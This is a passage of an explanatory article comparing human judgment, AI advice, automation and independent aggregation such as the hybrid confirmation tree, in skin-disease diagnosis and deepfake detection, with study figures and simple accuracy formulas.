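Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy much less than that of lay people or viewers of the political leaders' deepfakes. Some of the difference arises because the doctors were seldom right before they saw the advice. To adjust for this, the last column below divides the points each group lost by its accuracy before advice. For doctors and lay people, it uses their overall accuracy because the sources don't give a separate figure for the cases with wrong advice.

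| Group | Type of answer | Right before advice | Points lost to wrong advice | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, 2024 | free text | 27% | 1.2 | 4% |
| Primary-care doctors, 2024 | free text | 13% | 1.2 | 9% |
| Lay people, prediction only | melanoma or mole | 70% | 14.6 | 21% |
| Lay people, written explanation | melanoma or mole | 70% | 21.1 | 30% |
| Viewers of leaders' deepfakes | real or fake | 63% | 18.5 | 29% |

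The doctors are still well ahead. Expertise is the obvious explanation, and it fits the finding that dermatologists lost a smaller share than generalists, although neither group's loss was statistically significant.

The type of answer may matter as much as training. A doctor listing several diagnoses can add a doubtful AI suggestion in second place and keep the original diagnosis first, but someone deciding between melanoma and a mole has to give up their own answer to accept a different one from the AI. In these experiments, only the doctors had medical training, and only they could list several diagnoses, so the results fit either explanation.

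Feedback could also have helped, because the doctors in 2024 saw the right answer after every case. They evidently learned from it. On the 236 photographs for which both classifiers gave the same prediction, dermatologists who had been working with the better classifier changed their list 47% of the time, compared with 40% for those who had the weaker one. For primary-care doctors, the figures were 61% and 54%. Nobody had told them how accurate their classifier was, so they must have judged it from experience.

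But a doctor can learn how far to trust a classifier in general without learning which of its suggestions are wrong. Xu and colleagues say they gave feedback only on practice questions, and wrong advice did little harm to the doctors in their study either. All three explanations remain hypotheses. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to vary the type of answer and the feedback independently, with both experts and lay people.

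### The limits of a photograph

The doctors in both experiments judged from a single photograph. In person, they could have changed the light and the angle, and asked about symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. The task is realistic, because patients send doctors photographs with little context. Still, Groh and colleagues attribute the doctors' low scores partly to the missing information.

The 2024 image set had a different mix of diseases from what a doctor would normally see. It included 48 photographs of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, which affects fewer than one person in 10,000, and only 31 of atopic dermatitis, which affects more than one in 40. The researchers chose diseases for which they expected accuracy to differ by skin tone. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often doctors would be right in a clinic, with or without advice.

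It is hard to know how a full examination would change the effect of wrong advice. A patient's history might expose a mistake that the photograph does not. But if the examination made doctors right more often, wrong advice could overturn more correct diagnoses. Doctors can also refer a patient to a dermatologist instead of accepting or rejecting a suggestion. In 2024, primary-care doctors said they would do this in 28% of cases, and the dermatologist might catch the error before treatment began.

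## Is collaboration better than leaving the judgment to AI?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI's advice made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying the AI every time. If accuracy is all that matters, this favors automation. The case for collaboration is strongest where people have information the AI lacks, or where the AI is not much more accurate than they are. Otherwise, letting people overrule the AI tends to make the results worse.

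### Groh's case for keeping people involved

Groh and colleagues concluded that the model was "not ready to replace humans in detecting real-world deepfakes" because it was confidently wrong about unfamiliar videos, the deepfakes of Putin and Kim. They expected teams of people to moderate social media videos more accurately than the model could.

Groh and his colleagues thought people needed to see more than the model's prediction, because wrong predictions had misled participants. They proposed adding the model's track record on each type of video. For groups, they suggested looking for better ways to combine answers than a plain average. They also hoped explanations would help, but Groh's later experiment with Xu weakened the case for that.

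Groh and colleagues did not test the interface. It could use the model's track record to warn viewers that the model struggles when two people are in shot, but the model has no track record on a new kind of deepfake. In that case, the interface could at most warn that a video looks unlike the ones the model trained on. That warning might have been enough for the videos of Putin and Kim, if the system had detected the difference.

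### The case for automation

In medicine, some experts now argue that people should leave the judgment to AI. On 17 August 2026, the journal *JAMA* published an opinion article called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health. Vinod Khosla backs OpenAI, according to the newsletter Fitt Insider, so both Khoslas could profit if the article's prediction came true.

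The four argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect that by 2030 it will be ready to do some of this work without a doctor. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* describes some of their evidence, including a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in about 16% of 302 cases.

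The article rejects the idea that a doctor using AI might do better than AI alone when the AI is already better than doctors. It argues that when AI alone beats humans alone, adding the humans makes the results worse. Emanuel gave Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. It would make one mistake in a thousand cases, so a doctor who caught that mistake but wrongly overruled the AI twice would do more harm than good.

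John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that some of the cited studies are simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradict the article's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wired* report. He also cites research from February 2026 in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," he told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

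The chatbot research matters because an AI that diagnoses well from a written case may do badly when a worried patient has to supply the facts. But the research doesn't show that a doctor with AI would diagnose better than an AI that was good at asking questions.

Other critics concede more about AI's accuracy. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will eventually make sense of messy real cases, which many doctors had thought only a human could do. He objects that the article neglects the other things doctors offer and patients value. The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that a human must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). The medical news service epocrates notes that regulation and liability rules are still based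 on the assumption that a human is supervising.

These reasons for keeping a doctor don't give us reason to expect better diagnoses. Groh's argument is about accuracy, so supporting it requires evidence that people's corrections fix more errors than they introduce.

### Do people improve on a better AI?

People and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. This is how *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of earlier experiments.

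Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*. A good AI generally makes people more accurate (augmentation), but in the vast majority of cases the team still does worse than the AI alone, so complementarity is rare. One reason may be that people correct the wrong things. Hemmer and colleagues cite a 1999 study of forecasting in which people often adjusted forecasts that were already reliable and left alone the ones that needed changing.

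Hemmer and colleagues did achieve complementarity in two experiments. In one, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, while people saw its estimate and a photograph of the house. In the other, people and an AI classified images, and each did well on images that the other did poorly on. People could therefore contribute information that the AI lacked in the first experiment and an ability that it lacked in the second.

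Medical tests often remove that advantage by giving the doctor and the AI the same written case. In *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, the 2026 article *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* accepts that AI alone can do better at complex medical reasoning than people with access to the same AI, but adds that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

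Teaching doctors to check AI doesn't guarantee that they will catch its mistakes. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and then worked through six written cases. Physicians who could consult accurate AI advice throughout averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. An AI working alone would have made all the planted errors with nobody to catch them, so this result is not evidence for automation.

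### Combining separate answers

Someone who receives advice has to judge both the case and the AI. Independent aggregation takes away the job of judging the AI.

Berger and colleagues studied a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person, the tie-breaker, judges the case and gives the final answer. Neither person sees the AI's answer before judging.

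The researchers used answers that people had already given without advice, rather than running new experiments, and calculated the decision the tree would have produced for different pairs of people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applies this method to six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and world events. *Beyond AI advice* uses ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, and compares the tree with people who received AI advice. Both papers include Groh's deepfake data.

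The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. On Groh's videos it was 4.6 points more accurate (95% interval 1.1 to 7.8), and it needed a tie-breaker 42% of the time. The tree's advantage over advice was 8.4 points for the least accurate third of viewers, but only 0.9 points for the most accurate third, a difference that could be chance.

Advice did worse mainly because people ignored it. When the AI was right and a person had disagreed with it, the person switched only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. Automation bias is a real danger, but people in these experiments lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

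The tree does worse than advice when the AI is wrong. People who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice, whereas tie-breakers chose the right answer in only 47% of such disputes. The deepfakes of Kim and Putin show how this could matter. The model classified both as real, so the tree would have identified them as fake only if both people did. Before advice, 56% of viewers were right about Kim and 70% about Putin, so two viewers picked at random would both be right 31% and 49% of the time. Viewers who saw the model's advice did slightly better, at 34% and 55%. (This calculation is not in either paper.)

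### When does the tree beat the AI?

Suppose that each person is right with probability *h*, that the AI is right with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. If the AI is right, the tree fails only when both people are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)². If the AI is wrong, both people have to be right, which has probability *h*². Weighting these by how often the AI is right and wrong gives the tree's accuracy:

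*h*² + 2*ha*(1 − *h*).

In Groh's experiment, people were right 66% of the time and the model 80%. The formula puts the tree's accuracy at 79.5%, just below that of the model alone. The tree differs from the model only in disputed cases, where it uses the tie-breaker's answer. With these figures, the model would be right in 67% of disputed cases and the tie-breaker in 66%.

Small changes can therefore tip the balance:

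| Each person | AI alone | Tree | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 80% | 79.5% | AI alone |
| 70% | 80% | 82.6% | tree |
| 66% | 65% | 72.7% | tree |
| 66% | 90% | 84.0% | AI alone |
| 80% | 90% | 92.8% | tree |

The third row uses the model's accuracy on all 4,000 contest videos. At that accuracy, the tree would be well worth the extra work.

An organisation could also save its best people for the disputes. If the first viewer is right 66% of the time and the tie-breaker 75%, the tree is right 83% of the time with the 80% model. But both people would have to be right about 97% of the time for the tree just to match Emanuel's 99.9% AI.

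The formula also gives an optimistic estimate, because people tend to get the same cases wrong, which makes agreement between two people weaker evidence than it seems. In all six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, including Groh's, the tree scored below the AI alone. It did beat a majority vote of three people, by 7.9 points on Groh's videos, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments across the six datasets.

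The tree is therefore usually a better way to involve people than advice, but these results don't show that involving people beats automation. The tree may appeal to organisations that need a human to approve every decision, because at least one person has always reached the final answer independently. Larger groups may do better. In Groh's work, the crowd's mean answer after advice outperformed the model by one measure. Postiglione and colleagues averaged the answers of people and detectors, and the combined answers beat both on a standard benchmark.

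### Deciding which judgments to automate

An organisation could automate some decisions, give people AI advice on others, and leave the rest to people alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to work out when each arrangement is best.

Their model assumes that people make the mistake of correlation neglect, treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence even when it rests on information they already have. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it, the chance rises to 83%, provided they used different evidence. If they both read the same X-ray, the AI's agreement adds much less, and a doctor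 who still believed the chance was 83% would be far too confident.

The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is higher when the information tracks the truth more closely. To simplify, give the person's own information a precision of 1, and give what was known beforehand a precision of 1 too. Let *x* be the precision of the AI's information, and let *λ* be the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared errors are then:

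- person alone: 1/2
- AI alone: 1/(1 + *x*)
- person with advice: 1/(2 + *x*) + 2*λx*/(2 + *x*)²

The last term in the formula for advice is the cost of overlap. With no overlap it disappears, and the person with advice beats both the person alone and the AI alone. As overlap grows, the range in which advice is the best choice shrinks:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | AI alone is best |
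|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | *x* below 1.55 | *x* above 1.55 |
| 67% | *x* below 0.68 | *x* from 0.68 to 1.10 | *x* above 1.10 |
| 85% | *x* below 1 | never | *x* above 1 |

In this model, if the AI keeps improving while the overlap and people's habits stay the same, automation eventually outperforms collaboration. This happens because people misuse the AI's advice, not because they have nothing to add. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and training people to notice when advice repeats what they already know.

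The theory still needs testing, because Amin and colleagues did not measure overlap in any real task. It also leaves out people's tendency to ignore good advice, which was the larger problem in *Beyond AI advice*.

Groh's approach seems most promising when the person and the AI have different information. In the skin-disease experiments, doctors and the AI saw the same photograph, so their information probably overlapped a lot. Examining the patient in person would give the doctor additional information, which could make collaboration more valuable unless the AI got it too.

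The track records that Groh and colleagues wanted to show viewers could also help divide the work. A platform might send ordinary face swaps to the model and videos of political leaders to people. Viewers would no longer have to decide when to trust the model, although someone would still have to sort the videos correctly.

### Using AI to train people

AI can also help people before they face a real case, as in Groh's research on AI coaching for difficult conversations. People don't use the coach during the real conversation, so they have no AI advice to accept or reject.

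Whether practice with AI builds skill seems to depend on how people use it. *Beyond AI advice* cites early studies in which students learned less when they relied too heavily on AI, and others in which results were better when people first tried to solve the problem themselves.

The *JAMA* article predicts that AI's lead will grow, partly because doctors will lose skills. Training that made people more accurate would help counter that. By the confirmation tree's formula, two people who are each 66% accurate can improve on an AI that is up to 79% accurate. If training raised them to 70%, they could improve on one that is up to 84% accurate.
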